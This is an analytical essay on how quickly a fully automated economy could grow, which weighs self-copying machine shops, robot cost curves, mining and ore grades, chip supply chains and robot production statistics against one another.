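Cutting, bending and carrying get faster as machines get smaller, but many other processes don't. Electric motors and the oven that hardens the tools have to be larger in proportion. Carl Feynman thinks the shop can still work at a fifth of normal size despite these larger parts. He stopped at that size because smaller tools would require the unusual techniques of watchmakers.

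Steelmaking is harder to shrink. Molten steel loses heat through its surface, and a small batch has more surface relative to its weight, so it cools faster. Feynman guesses that a batch should be at least a cubic metre, enough steel for 100 Autofacs. At five batches a day, one mill could supply 15,000 of them. He would start building a mill once he had about 1,000 Autofacs, so at first it would be idle more than 90% of the time.

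Chemistry and electronics benefit even less from smaller equipment. A reaction takes about as long in a small vessel as in a large one at the same temperature, and the circuits on a chip are already about as small as anyone can make them.

A smaller robot also takes as much computing to control as a full-sized one. A thousand Autofacs need a thousand robot controllers, while full-sized machine shops of the same total weight need eight. If each controller required about $14,000 of computing hardware, as a human-level robot would on Binder's figures, a billion Autofacs would need $14 trillion of it, none of it made in the shed. Feynman points out that much of machining is waiting for the machine to finish, so many Autofacs could share one controller, but even a tenth of that sum would buy many data centres.

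The Autofac also imports its electronics and most of its other non-steel parts, in a "starter pack" that weighs about a kilogram. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, after three years. Half of their starter packs, or 500 million, would have to arrive in the last five weeks. The world makes only about 115 million smartphones in five weeks, or roughly 1.2 billion a year. One commenter argued that the pack would be a much larger share of the Autofac by price, or by the number of people needed to make it, than by weight.

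Another commenter had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. People still had to change worn cutting edges once or twice a shift and clear tangled metal shavings, sometimes every 15 minutes. The commenter estimated that automating the production of almost any metal part would take excellent engineers 100 to 1,000 years of work, and that circuit boards, chips, plastics, lubricants and furnace linings would take more. Even so, the partly automated machines were more productive than manual ones.

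Feynman accepted this as a fair description of current practice. He hoped that once a person had solved a problem for one Autofac, the solution could go to all the others as software. The plan can work only if new problems per Autofac fall faster than the number of Autofacs rises, and he admitted that he couldn't show they would.

A third commenter thought the shed was too small, because a system a thousand times as large could include better alloys, harder cutting tools and its own lubricant factory, and AI would greatly reduce the design effort saved by keeping the system simple. Feynman replied that speed matters more than efficiency, because a small, wasteful system that doubles every five weeks soon overtakes a large, efficient one that doubles every 25. That is true if both systems have all the inputs they need, but not if a shortage of chips holds back the small system's growth.

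The five-week figure is also less surprising given that, in Binder's tables, full-sized machine tools alone could already double in 20 days, far faster than the whole economy. Feynman gives a good reason to think small machine tools could copy themselves even faster, but a faster economy would also need better ways to make the things he imports.

### Extrapolating the fall in costs

Davidson and Hadshar get from today's machines to biological speeds by extrapolating their estimate that every one to five doublings in the number of robots halves a robot's cost, and with it the doubling time. They don't propose a design for machines that could double that fast.

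They then ask how far the number could rise. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to the Earth, so if robots used 5 percent of it and needed 100 watts each, like a human body, there would be enough for 10¹⁴ robots. That is a billion times as many, or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If n is the number of doublings needed to halve the cost, and the first doubling time is one year, the final one is

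1 year × (10⁹)^(−1/n)

The result is about six days with n = 5, about nine hours with n = 3, and 0.03 seconds with n = 1, which Davidson and Hadshar report as less than a second.

No robot population could double in 0.03 seconds. Light takes longer than that to cross the Earth, and a ribosome takes longer to add one amino acid to a protein. The formula gives this answer because it lets costs fall without limit, regardless of what it takes to heat metal or move an arm. The six days and nine hours come from the same formula with a different guess for n, so we shouldn't believe them just because they are less absurd.

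Davidson and Hadshar say the calculation suggests that robots could reach doubling times of days or weeks, like those of their biological examples, before running out of energy. But the longest of their three answers is more than ten million times the shortest. With a range that wide, the results were unlikely to conflict with the biological figures.

A delay between committing the materials and the first output changes the middle estimate a lot. Robots with a payback time of nine hours could double in number in about six hours if new robots started work at once. Doubling would take a little over two days with a delay of a week, and more than six days with a delay of a month.

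The note also warns that some other kind of equipment might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow overall growth, which can happen even if it is a small part of the cost. Suppose that 95 percent of the cost halves every three doublings and the other 5 percent every ten, the slow end of the note's range for energy industries. After a billionfold expansion, the doubling time is about two and a half days instead of nine hours, and the slow part makes up almost nine-tenths of the remaining cost. If that 5 percent never got cheaper, the doubling time could never fall below 18 days.

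Starting from humanoid robots raises a further problem. They are so new that a billionfold increase is conceivable, but most of what has to double is steel, machinery, buildings and power, which the world already makes in enormous quantities. Davidson and Hadshar themselves estimate that world energy use could rise by only three or four orders of magnitude. The table compares their calculation with one that uses 3.5 orders of magnitude, as a rough allowance for established industries.

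| Doublings needed to halve cost | Billionfold growth | Growth by 3.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 10 weeks |
| 3 | 9 hours | 3.5 weeks |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 3 hours |

The right-hand column is more believable, but it still has no minimum, and its bottom row is far too fast for an economy that has to build steelworks. The other two rows are close to the range between flies and rats, or a little slower. This mildly supports doubling times of weeks after a very large expansion, but hardly supports doubling times of hours.

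Very capable AI might learn more from each robot built than people do. A commenter suggested that costs would then fall faster with every doubling. One of the note's authors instead expected a single jump, after which costs would fall at the same rate per doubling as before. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, a given doubling time would be reached with a tenth as many robots. With n = 3, doubling would be about twice as fast after the jump. Learning curves from human industries can't show whether better thinking can replace experience of building things or only make better use of it.

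## Mining, supply chains and coordination

However cheap robots get, they will still need metal from mines and parts from a long chain of suppliers, and somebody or something has to make all of it arrive and work together. Wage payback and energy payback leave most of this out, and fruit flies can reproduce without mines. Binder's input-output tables include mines and suppliers, but they describe today's economy, which grows by a few percent a year. An economy that doubled every year would quickly use up its best ore, lose far more from each week that goods spent in transit, and depend on mostly new industrial plants.

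### Falling ore grades

Miners tend to dig the richest ore they can reach first. The average copper ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent now, so a ton of copper takes about 200 tons of rock. Halving the grade doubles the rock that miners must dig, haul and crush per ton of copper, and roughly doubles the machinery they need to do it. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills first concentrate the ore to about 30 percent copper whatever its grade.

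In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder uses this relationship to estimate how much more capital it would take to produce a ton of copper in a larger economy. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of equipment would therefore take about another 800 million tons.

| Size of the economy | Grade of the next ore | Rock per ton of copper | Capital per ton, compared with now |
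|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tons | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tons | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tons | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tons | 3.3 |

The last column is 0.5 percent divided by the new grade. Fizaine and Court, whom Binder cites, found across 34 metals that the total energy required rises more slowly than this ratio, because smelting takes no more energy. The energy for mining and milling alone rises somewhat faster than the ratio, because poorer ore needs finer grinding.

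The bottom row is doubtful because ten times as much copper in use would take 7,200 million more tons, and Binder's figure for all the copper left, including undiscovered deposits, is 5,000 to 6,000 million. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, most copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals instead of forming grains that a mill can separate, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times as large would have to use less copper per machine. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, since an aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper cable to carry the same current but weighs half as much.

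Iron and aluminium are hardly a problem. In an economy ten times as large, they would need about 1.4 times as much capital per ton, while nickel would need four times as much. Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets keep working when hot, would need seven times as much, because miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in material to get enough of it.

Poorer metal ores would have little effect on the growth rate, because mining is only about 4 percent of the supply chain for new capital. Binder estimates that they would lower it by about 0.02 per year, from 0.79 to 0.77 when plants run day and night. The doubling time would rise by about eight days, from 10.5 months to 10.8. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, the doubling time would rise by only about 16 days.

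Costs have recently risen faster than the grade formula predicts. According to *Acid test*, an article on the 2026 minerals outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA), average copper grades have fallen 40 percent since 1991. Under the formula, that decline would raise capital per ton by two-thirds over 35 years, but the capital needed to expand existing mines has risen 65 percent since 2020. Most of that increase must have causes other than geology. On Binder's figures, though, another increase of the same size would barely change the doubling time.

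Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that resources will be the limit. In a footnote to Forethought's note, they argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less, or improved mining. That record is encouraging, but people had decades to adjust, and at one doubling a year the economy would grow tenfold in a little over three years.

### Replacing fossil fuels

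Fuel is a much bigger problem than metal because copper stays in use after it is mined, while oil is burned. Binder estimates that about half of all recoverable oil is already gone and that the rest could support roughly one doubling of the world's capital. Gas could support about three. A reader pointed out that factories can already turn gas or coal into oil, and there is enough coal for many doublings, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

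The table shows Binder's estimates for an economy that runs on one kind of energy, with plants working day and night. The solar and nuclear figures use projected costs for 2030. Construction lags and consumption would slow growth further in every case.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as now | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
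| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18.5 months |

Switching to solar adds eight months, about 30 times as much as using poorer metal ores adds. A reader objected that four hours of batteries can't make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, so the switch would probably add more in practice.

Binder's main estimate, a doubling time of 14 months before consumption, makes too little allowance for this. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining, oil and gas to cover both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, but this lowers the growth rate only to 0.70. If the economy had to run on the solar grid in the table, the same construction lags would bring the rate down to about 0.40 and the doubling time up to about 21 months. An economy that burned gas for its first few doublings could delay this slowdown, and lighter solar designs might be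 developed in the meantime.

### How long a mine takes to open

These calculations assume that mining companies can add capacity as soon as they can pay for it. The IEA found that 35 mining projects that started up between 2010 and 2019 took almost 17 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to the Mining Association of Canada's *2023 Report* (2023). Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, used S&P Global data and found an average of 16 years for 232 mines. The 203 already operating averaged 14 years, and the other 29, which have been through feasibility studies but haven't opened, will take nearly 30.

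If every new mine really needed 16 years, growth in metal supply would have to come from existing mines and known deposits for the first 16 years of a robot boom. But construction takes only a small part of that time. The site Crux Investor reports how an earlier S&P average of 16.3 years breaks down:

- Discovery, exploration and studies took 12.3 years.
- The gap between the end of the studies and the start of construction lasted 1.7 years.
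- Construction took 2.3 years, or 14 percent of the total.

The/time spent on permits is harder to estimate, because companies apply for some of them during the first stage. S&P Global attributes the second stage to raising money and getting construction permits. Financing problems can delay a mine for longer than permitting does. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, and S&P Global attributes delays in the 12 years after its feasibility studies to ownership changes and trouble raising capital.

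Mine lead times seem to be getting longer. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) puts the average at 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. Part of the trend may come from the sample. Manalo's 2026 study covers only mines discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025, so any that opened in the 1990s took at most ten years.

Capable AI could do the studies for a copper mine in days, and investors expecting the economy to double every year wouldn't wait long to finance it. Exploration requires drilling, but a large fleet of robots could drill many holes at once. A government or community can still refuse permission, however good the paperwork is. Ecuador licensed the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked the licence four months later, after Indigenous groups and farmers protested that the project was near an important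 water source. Binder's faster scenarios set all regulatory time to zero, which is a prediction about politics.

If building a mine took only the physical work, mines would add little to the doubling time. Money for a 2.3-year build is spent, on average, a bit over a year before the mine opens, compared with the six months Binder assumes for buildings. With mining at 4 percent of what has to double, the extra wait lengthens a 14-month doubling time by about a week. Even if all spending on mines sat idle for 16 years, the economy would double in just under three years, once enough mines were in development.

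The IEA's *Overview of outlook for key minerals* projects that copper demand will grow by only 30 percent by 2040 under present policies. Even so, existing mines and announced projects would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2035. High prices would bring forward unannounced projects, and some mines now waiting for permits have finished exploration. But copper supply looks very unlikely to double within two years of full automation without large reserves of half-built mines.

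Recycling wouldn't supply enough metal. The IEA expects it to reduce the need for new copper mines by 35 percent by 2050, with the economy growing at ordinary rates. If the economy doubled every year, equipment scrapped after 20 years would supply about a millionth of the metal builders needed by then.

### Delays along the supply chain

A wait at one factory delays the return on everything that already went into the product. Suppose a smelter ships aluminium to a cable maker, who ships cable to a solar farm, and each shipment takes twelve days. The electricity used in smelting then yields no return for at least 24 days. If the ore also takes twelve days to get from the mine to the smelter, the energy used to dig it yields no return for at least 36. Each delay multiplies the cost of the earlier work by exp(g × delay), so together the delays multiply it by exp(g × total delay).

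Binder tested the effect of delays on the lightweight solar system that could double in about 16 days. In that design, energy passes through two or three transfers between the mine and the finished solar field. With a twelve-day delay at each of three transfers, materials are held up for 36 days, in which time they could have multiplied almost fivefold elsewhere at a 16-day doubling time. Even with these delays, the shortest doubling time for all four versions of the design stays between about ten days and a month. The loss levels off because, when growth is slower, less growth is forgone while materials wait.

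The same delays matter less in an economy that doubles in 14 months. If all new equipment passed through three supply chain links, adding twelve days to each would lengthen the doubling time by about three weeks. Adding three months to each would lengthen it to about 19 months, so only very slow supply chains would make a large difference.

Many suppliers are that slow now. Buyers can wait years for a large power transformer, but making one takes about three months and the rest of the wait is time in the queue, according to the third part of *The AI industrial explosion*. Binder counts only the manufacturing time, reasoning that a backlog reflects a shortage of factories, which the model already accounts for. He uses three days for steel and one to three weeks for most manufactured goods.

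That is fair once every industry is growing in step, but queues would be worst at the start, when everyone wanted the same machines. Construction delays also slow growth more at the start, because no new capacity is already being built. In the second part of *The AI industrial explosion*, average delays of roughly four to six months lengthen the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four.

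An average delay also doesn't account for the chance that one link in the supply chain breaks. According to the IEA, sulphuric acid, which is used to process copper, lithium and rare earths, became a bottleneck in 2026 after events in the Middle East and Chinese export controls. The agency projects that if China stopped supplying rare earths in 2035, the rest of the world would have only 35 to 40 percent of what it needed. This risk doesn't arise in Binder's closed-economy model, which assumes that all the missing industries exist at home.

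### The dispute over chips

Chips have the longest and most specialised supply chain. Some readers of Binder's first essay disputed his view that extra chip plants could make up for their long lead times.

A rough calculation supports Binder. If chip plants and their tools are 5 percent of everything that has to double, and each dollar spent on them produces nothing for two and a half years, the economy's doubling time rises from 14 months to 15.5. A six-year wait raises it to 20 months. The slowdown is bearable because the plants and tools are such a small share of the economy. But even with the shorter wait, planners would have to start building the plants when the economy was a quarter of the size it would reach by the time they opened.

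One of the critics replied that everything depended on whether huge spending could speed up such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another pointed out that only the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits using light of very short wavelength and are made by only one company, ASML in the Netherlands. Older kinds of chip might be much easier to make in quantity. Using them for AI would take more chips and more power, but an economy short of EUV machines might accept that.

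An engineer at a Samsung chip plant makes the pessimistic case in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. An EUV machine costs about $300 million, and assembling and installing one takes seven to nine months. A new plant takes two to four years to build. Engineers then have to run silicon wafers through thousands of steps, find out why some chips fail, adjust the process and try again. This has taken one to two years at the most advanced plants. AI could analyse each run faster, but a single run can take months.

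The engineer concludes that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14 percent a year to between 17 and 18 percent. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five.

The delays in that essay are good evidence, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Taking seven months to assemble a machine delays the arrival of the next one, but it doesn't limit how many a company can assemble at once. The engineer also argues that robots would add little because chip plants are already automated except for repairs. That is true of an existing plant's output, but robots could also build more plants, and more factories for the machines' lenses and lasers. The engineer calls the 20 to 30 percent gain "ultimately a guess".

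Long lead times alone probably wouldn't stop the economy from doubling in under two years. Chips would be a more serious limit if some step in making them depended on skills that only a few hundred people had and that AI couldn't quickly learn. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that chip production probably has the longest delay of the ways AI could speed up its own progress, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says new chip-making capacity takes several years. Neither point shows how fast a steadily growing chip industry could double.

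### What coordination costs

Coordination here means getting thousands of parts to the right place on time, bringing new plants into full operation, passing on unwritten know-how, and fixing faults. Neither Binder nor Davidson and Hadshar estimate its effect separately. Binder's tables include the ordinary coordination problems of today's factories because they record what those factories actually produce, but they can't include any extra problems that come from growing 20 times as fast.

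If a machine has 1,000 parts and each has a 99.9 percent chance of arriving on time, there is only a 37 percent chance that they all do. Factories keep spares to avoid these delays. Keeping a month's stock of everything would tie up about 5 percent more capital if the doubling time were 14 months, and more than 40 percent more if it were two months, so better forecasting would be very valuable in an economy growing very fast.

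New plants cause a larger loss. Suppose every plant runs at half capacity for its first six months while its operators find the faults. In an economy growing by 3 percent a year, hardly any plants are that new, so the loss is less than 1 percent of output. If the economy doubled every 14 months, a quarter of all plants would be less than six months old and the loss would be 13 percent. That loss would slow growth, which would in turn reduce the share of new plants, and the doubling time would settle at nearly 16 months.

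Davidson and Hadshar give no data for the large cost penalty they expect from rushing construction, and the recent US factory boom is only rough evidence of one. The largest penalty worth accepting is easier to calculate. Getting a finished plant three months sooner is worth paying about 16 percent more if the doubling time is 14 months, and nearly three times the usual price if it is two months. If the economy doubled every year or so, builders would mostly work at a sensible pace and accept the delay, so enormous rush costs are a problem mainly for the fastest forecasts.

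AI could remove some of these delays but not others:

| Delay | Present length | What AI might remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a chip plant | 18–38 months | 3–6 months, by the Samsung engineer's estimate | Construction and installing tools |
| Making an advanced chip | About 90 days | Waiting between machines | Thousands of process steps |
| Testing new equipment | Weeks to months | Time spent diagnosing faults | Running it long enough for faults to appear |
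| Concrete reaching full strength | About a month | Very little | The chemical reaction |

Binder is more optimistic than the engineer. He assumes that AI and robots would make most production, including chips, about three times as fast, and would also bring new plants to full operation about three times as fast. He does assume that hardening concrete, curing furnace linings and gradually improving a new chip plant each have a physical minimum time. The threefold figure is untested, since no one has run a plant this way.

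### Know-how that nobody has written down

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, disagree about when AI could sustain itself and grow without human work. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

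Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. He expects similar gaps in knowledge throughout the economy, along with countless small physical jobs in scattered places, such as the 1 percent of the work at a mine in Chile that might still need a person on site.

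Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this kind of knowledge, so AI might have learned it before anyone needed AI to work alone. She adds that very capable AI could work out what was missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee's thought experiment is harsher than automation would normally be, because in practice the experts would still be around. Employers could pay them to teach, and could record their work with cameras and sensors. But Cotra's first reply is strongest where the profits are large. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that companies may have much less reason to automate the thousands of suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work at those suppliers, so her forecast depends on robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs quickly.

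Unwritten knowledge probably affects when fast growth begins more than how long each doubling takes. If AI can copy what it learns about one furnace to every similar one, each doubling would need new know-how only where something had changed, such as a different ore, a new supplier or a larger plant. Repairs wouldn't become rarer in the same way, because copying software to more robots doesn't stop their parts from wearing out. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

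## Robot production today and the first years of a build-out

Some robots and solar panels already pay for themselves within a few years, but their numbers grow much more slowly than those payback times would allow.

### How fast robot output is growing

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world makes and how quickly that number could rise. They looked at recent growth and at industries that expanded in wartime, then checked the results against factory construction times and the supply of parts. They assumed that human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and mostly set aside robots that build robots, so their estimates describe how fast the existing economy could produce robots.

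| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average of the five doubling times is about three years, but the longest is 16 times the shortest. Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid figure much. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than doubling a large industry, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

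Industrial robots, which are mostly arms, have the longest record. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the stock grew by 9 percent in 2025 to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. At 9 percent a year, it doubles every eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots, but the stock rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new ones must have replaced robots that went out of use. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. At that rate of growth, annual installations would double in about nine years.

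Growth is faster in China, where factories installed 20 percent more robots than the year before. China's output of industrial robots rose by 28 percent in 2025, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. At that rate, output would double in under three years.

### What a rush for robots could achieve

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would rise sharply. To estimate how robot makers would respond, Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies. The Second World War raised the growth of American fighter plane output from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

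Drone output now grows about 1.29-fold a year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 gives 1.8, or a doubling every 14 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 2.8, or a doubling every 8 months. Denain and Rivière give a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for established types of robot in general. Their other cases vary more. American synthetic rubber output went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, while the growth factor for the small attack drones used in Ukraine rose only about 1.2-fold.

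Building or converting factories would delay the response. Building a new robot factory in China takes 6 to 9 months at best and usually 10 to 12, while in most Western countries it takes more than two years. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, and Denain and Rivière estimate from battery and car plants that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run it. That may be too low, since the robot maker Agility plans to employ 500 people in a factory of 70,000 square feet. At that ratio, the larger space would need nearly 800,000 people, though big plants would probably need fewer people per robot.

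The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times humanoid output in 2025, but building that many would leave none of these reducers for other products. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful by comparison.

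Gear makers can expand, and they don't need the clean rooms that chipmakers do. Denain and Rivière think that by 2030 output could quadruple on present plans, or rise 10- to 30-fold in a rushed build-out. The faster growth would mean output doubling roughly every 12 to 17 months from April 2026, when they published their study.

They then suppose that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, when makers are producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Even the lower range requires output to double every 9 to 12 months. So an industry run by people could apparently double its robot output every year for a few years, with the rest of the economy supplying the steel, power and labour.

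### Robots that pay for themselves but don't multiply

*Industrial robot costs*, a collection of more than 20 case studies by the consultancy Thunder Said Energy, gives an average payback time of 1.5 years. A typical robot costs $130,000 to install and replaces 1.3 jobs. The payback time implies savings of about $87,000 a year, or $67,000 per job, which is believable for a rich country. In *Cobots*, UBS calculated payback times of less than two years for collaborative robots, which are arms designed to work next to people. Tobe (2015), in *China calls for “industrial robot revolution”*, cited analysts' estimates that payback in China had fallen from 11.8 years in 2008 to 1.7 years.

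Short paybacks aren't new. *Three‐year payback makes installing robots all worthwhile* (Hartley, 1981) described a small Japanese company that expected an investment that included 11 robots to pay for itself within three years.

None of these figures comes from a random sample, and companies are more likely to publicise installations that worked, so the true average payback time is probably longer than 1.5 years, perhaps two or three. That is much longer than the wage-payback estimates for future humanoids, such as under six months in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

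The stock of robots takes eight years to double. If owners spent all the money their robots saved on more robots, the stock could double in about one year with a payback time of 1.5 years, or in about two with a payback time of three years, ignoring wear. If the payback time had been three years since 1981, full reinvestment would have multiplied the stock nearly 30,000-fold by 2025, even with a tenth of the robots wearing out every year. The gap is similar for solar panels, whose market takes about three years to double although their energy payback time is about one year.

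In 2025, factories installed robots equal to about 13 percent of the existing stock. With a payback time of 1.5 years, the existing robots saved enough that year to buy new ones equal to 67 percent of the stock. Spending on new robots was therefore equivalent to about a fifth of the savings, or two-fifths if payback takes three years.

### What holds purchases back

Limited demand probably explains most of the gap. The payback figures describe jobs that suit robots, and a factory that has automated its welding may have no other job where a second robot would pay off as quickly. Thunder Said Energy calls robot capability the main limit. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2019) used Danish customs records to identify firms that bought robots. These firms spent $311,000 on average, and 71 percent bought robots in only one year, so most weren't using the savings from one robot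 to buy the next.

Robot use has grown more slowly than the fall in prices might suggest. Graetz and Michaels (2015) found in *Robots at Work* that robot prices in six rich countries halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell by about four-fifths after adjusting for better quality. But across 17 countries, the number of robots per hour worked rose only 2.5-fold between 1993 and 2007, doubling about once a decade. Industries that used robots made up just under a third of the economy. The more robots an industry added, the smaller the extra gain in productivity.

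Full automation would remove the shortage of jobs suited to robots, because robots could then do all the work of making machines. But it wouldn't guarantee buyers for everything they made. In the fastest-growing economy, most buyers would be other machine-making industries.

An installed robot also costs much more than the robot alone. In *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robots that assemble parts by touch, an arm with its gripper and controller cost $30,000. Mounting hardware, safety paperwork and consumables raised that to $40,000, and tooling, cabling, an allowance for surprises and other items brought the complete system to about $60,000. Many factories also need cameras, custom tools and a specially built work area. Etienne Lacroix, in an interview in McKinsey's *The robotics revolution*, said that automation involves "a tremendous amount of manual integration".

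Installation costs explain why many jobs aren't worth automating, especially in small factories that often change what they make. They can't explain why robots with a payback time of 1.5 years don't multiply faster, because that figure already includes them. Installers can also be hard to find. In McKinsey's *Unlocking the industrial potential of robotics and automation*, 42 percent of the companies surveyed had trouble finding a supplier that could handle a whole project. Capable AI could do most of the design and programming, and robots could do the fitting, though the extra hardware would still cost money.

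Human labour limits growth in a more basic way. A robot that welds car doors saves wages but doesn't help make another robot. People still have to build, program and repair robots. A later version of the Danish study, Humlum (2021), found that firms adopting robots laid off production workers and hired tech workers. Full automation would remove this limit by definition.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models robots made by human-run industry separately from robots made by other robots. While robots are few, the robot-made part can sustain its own growth only if r/δ is greater than 1, where r is the number of new robots that each robot's work adds per year and δ is the fraction of robots that retire each year. If a robot lasts five years and does a tenth of the work of making a new one each year, it makes only half a replacement in its lifetime.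 Without human help, the robot population would then die out, just as a rat population would if females averaged half a daughter each.

The human-run part can still grow quickly. Zaccone and colleagues use a scenario in which humanoids increase from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050 without making one another, which means doubling every 18 months on average. (The starting figure is very approximate, since Epoch AI's estimate of production in 2025 alone is 16,000.)

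The last reason for the gap is that owners spend the savings on other things. A bakery that saves $87,000 a year with a robot might cut its prices, pay its shareholders or open another shop. Owners of solar panels mostly sell the electricity to households and businesses, not to panel factories. Full automation would make reinvestment more attractive but wouldn't force it.

### A small sector with outside money

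Even if full automation arrived tomorrow and the automated sector doubled every year, the whole economy would take several years to double, because the automated sector would start from almost nothing.

Binder shows this with a simple model. Investors put a fraction f of today's yearly output, Y, into a fully automated sector. The sector also reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the von Neumann growth rate, g. Then

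dK/dt = gK + fY

and, starting from zero,

K = (fY/g) × (exp(gt) − 1)

If producing a dollar of output a year takes k dollars of capital, the sector produces as much as the whole of today's economy when K reaches kY. Total output has then doubled, assuming the old economy stays the same size. This takes

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

About 13 percent of American output now goes into physical capital, and Binder treats that share as a rough upper limit on f. The table uses 13 percent for f, a doubling time of one year for the automated sector (g = 0.69), and three dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, which is roughly the present American ratio.

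| Years after the start | Automated output, compared with today's total | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 106% | 6% |
| 2 | 19% | 119% | 12% |
| 3 | 44% | 144% | 21% |
| 4 | 94% | 194% | 35% |
| 5 | 194% | 294% | 52% |

In the first year, the economy grows by only 6 percent, about as fast as some countries grow now. Total output takes 4.1 years to double, but only 1.5 more to double again, because by then most of the economy is automated. Halving the investment f slows the start by only about a year, since the automated sector needs one extra doubling to make up for it. Binder finds that the first doubling takes about five years with an investment of 13 percent, and about twelve with 0.1 percent.

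Outside investment matters mainly at the beginning. After one doubling time, which is a year here, the automated sector adds more to its own capital than investors do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "breakaway" for a similar change, the point at which automation can pay for its own growth. Before breakaway, an economy can become more and more automated while still depending on workers' savings.

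The model's assumption that all 13 percent goes to the automated sector is too optimistic, because nobody would then replace worn-out equipment in the rest of the economy, and output there would fall. But three dollars of capital per dollar of annual output is too pessimistic, because a sector that doubles every year by reinvesting everything must produce output equal to the value of its capital in about 1.4 years. With 1.4 dollars of capital instead, the first doubling would take just over three years.

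### Changing what the economy makes

Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries, each limited by the equipment and buildings it already has. A planner decides which industries to expand while keeping consumption at today's level. The best plan hardly depends on which product the planner eventually wants. The quickest way to make a lot more electricity or shoes, for example, is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the chosen product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem because the plan resembles a driver's detour to use a fast road.

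Machinery and metal production double within months because they are now small compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities take the longest because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's overall size. The table shows how long utility output takes to grow if all new production goes into further growth and new equipment works immediately.

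| How plants run | 2 times today | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

If plants run day and night, the construction lag is half a year and half of output is reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. This is close to Binder's summary, in which electricity takes four years to double and two more to double again. If the economy reinvested only 30 percent of output and the lag were a year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years and the second would take more than three.

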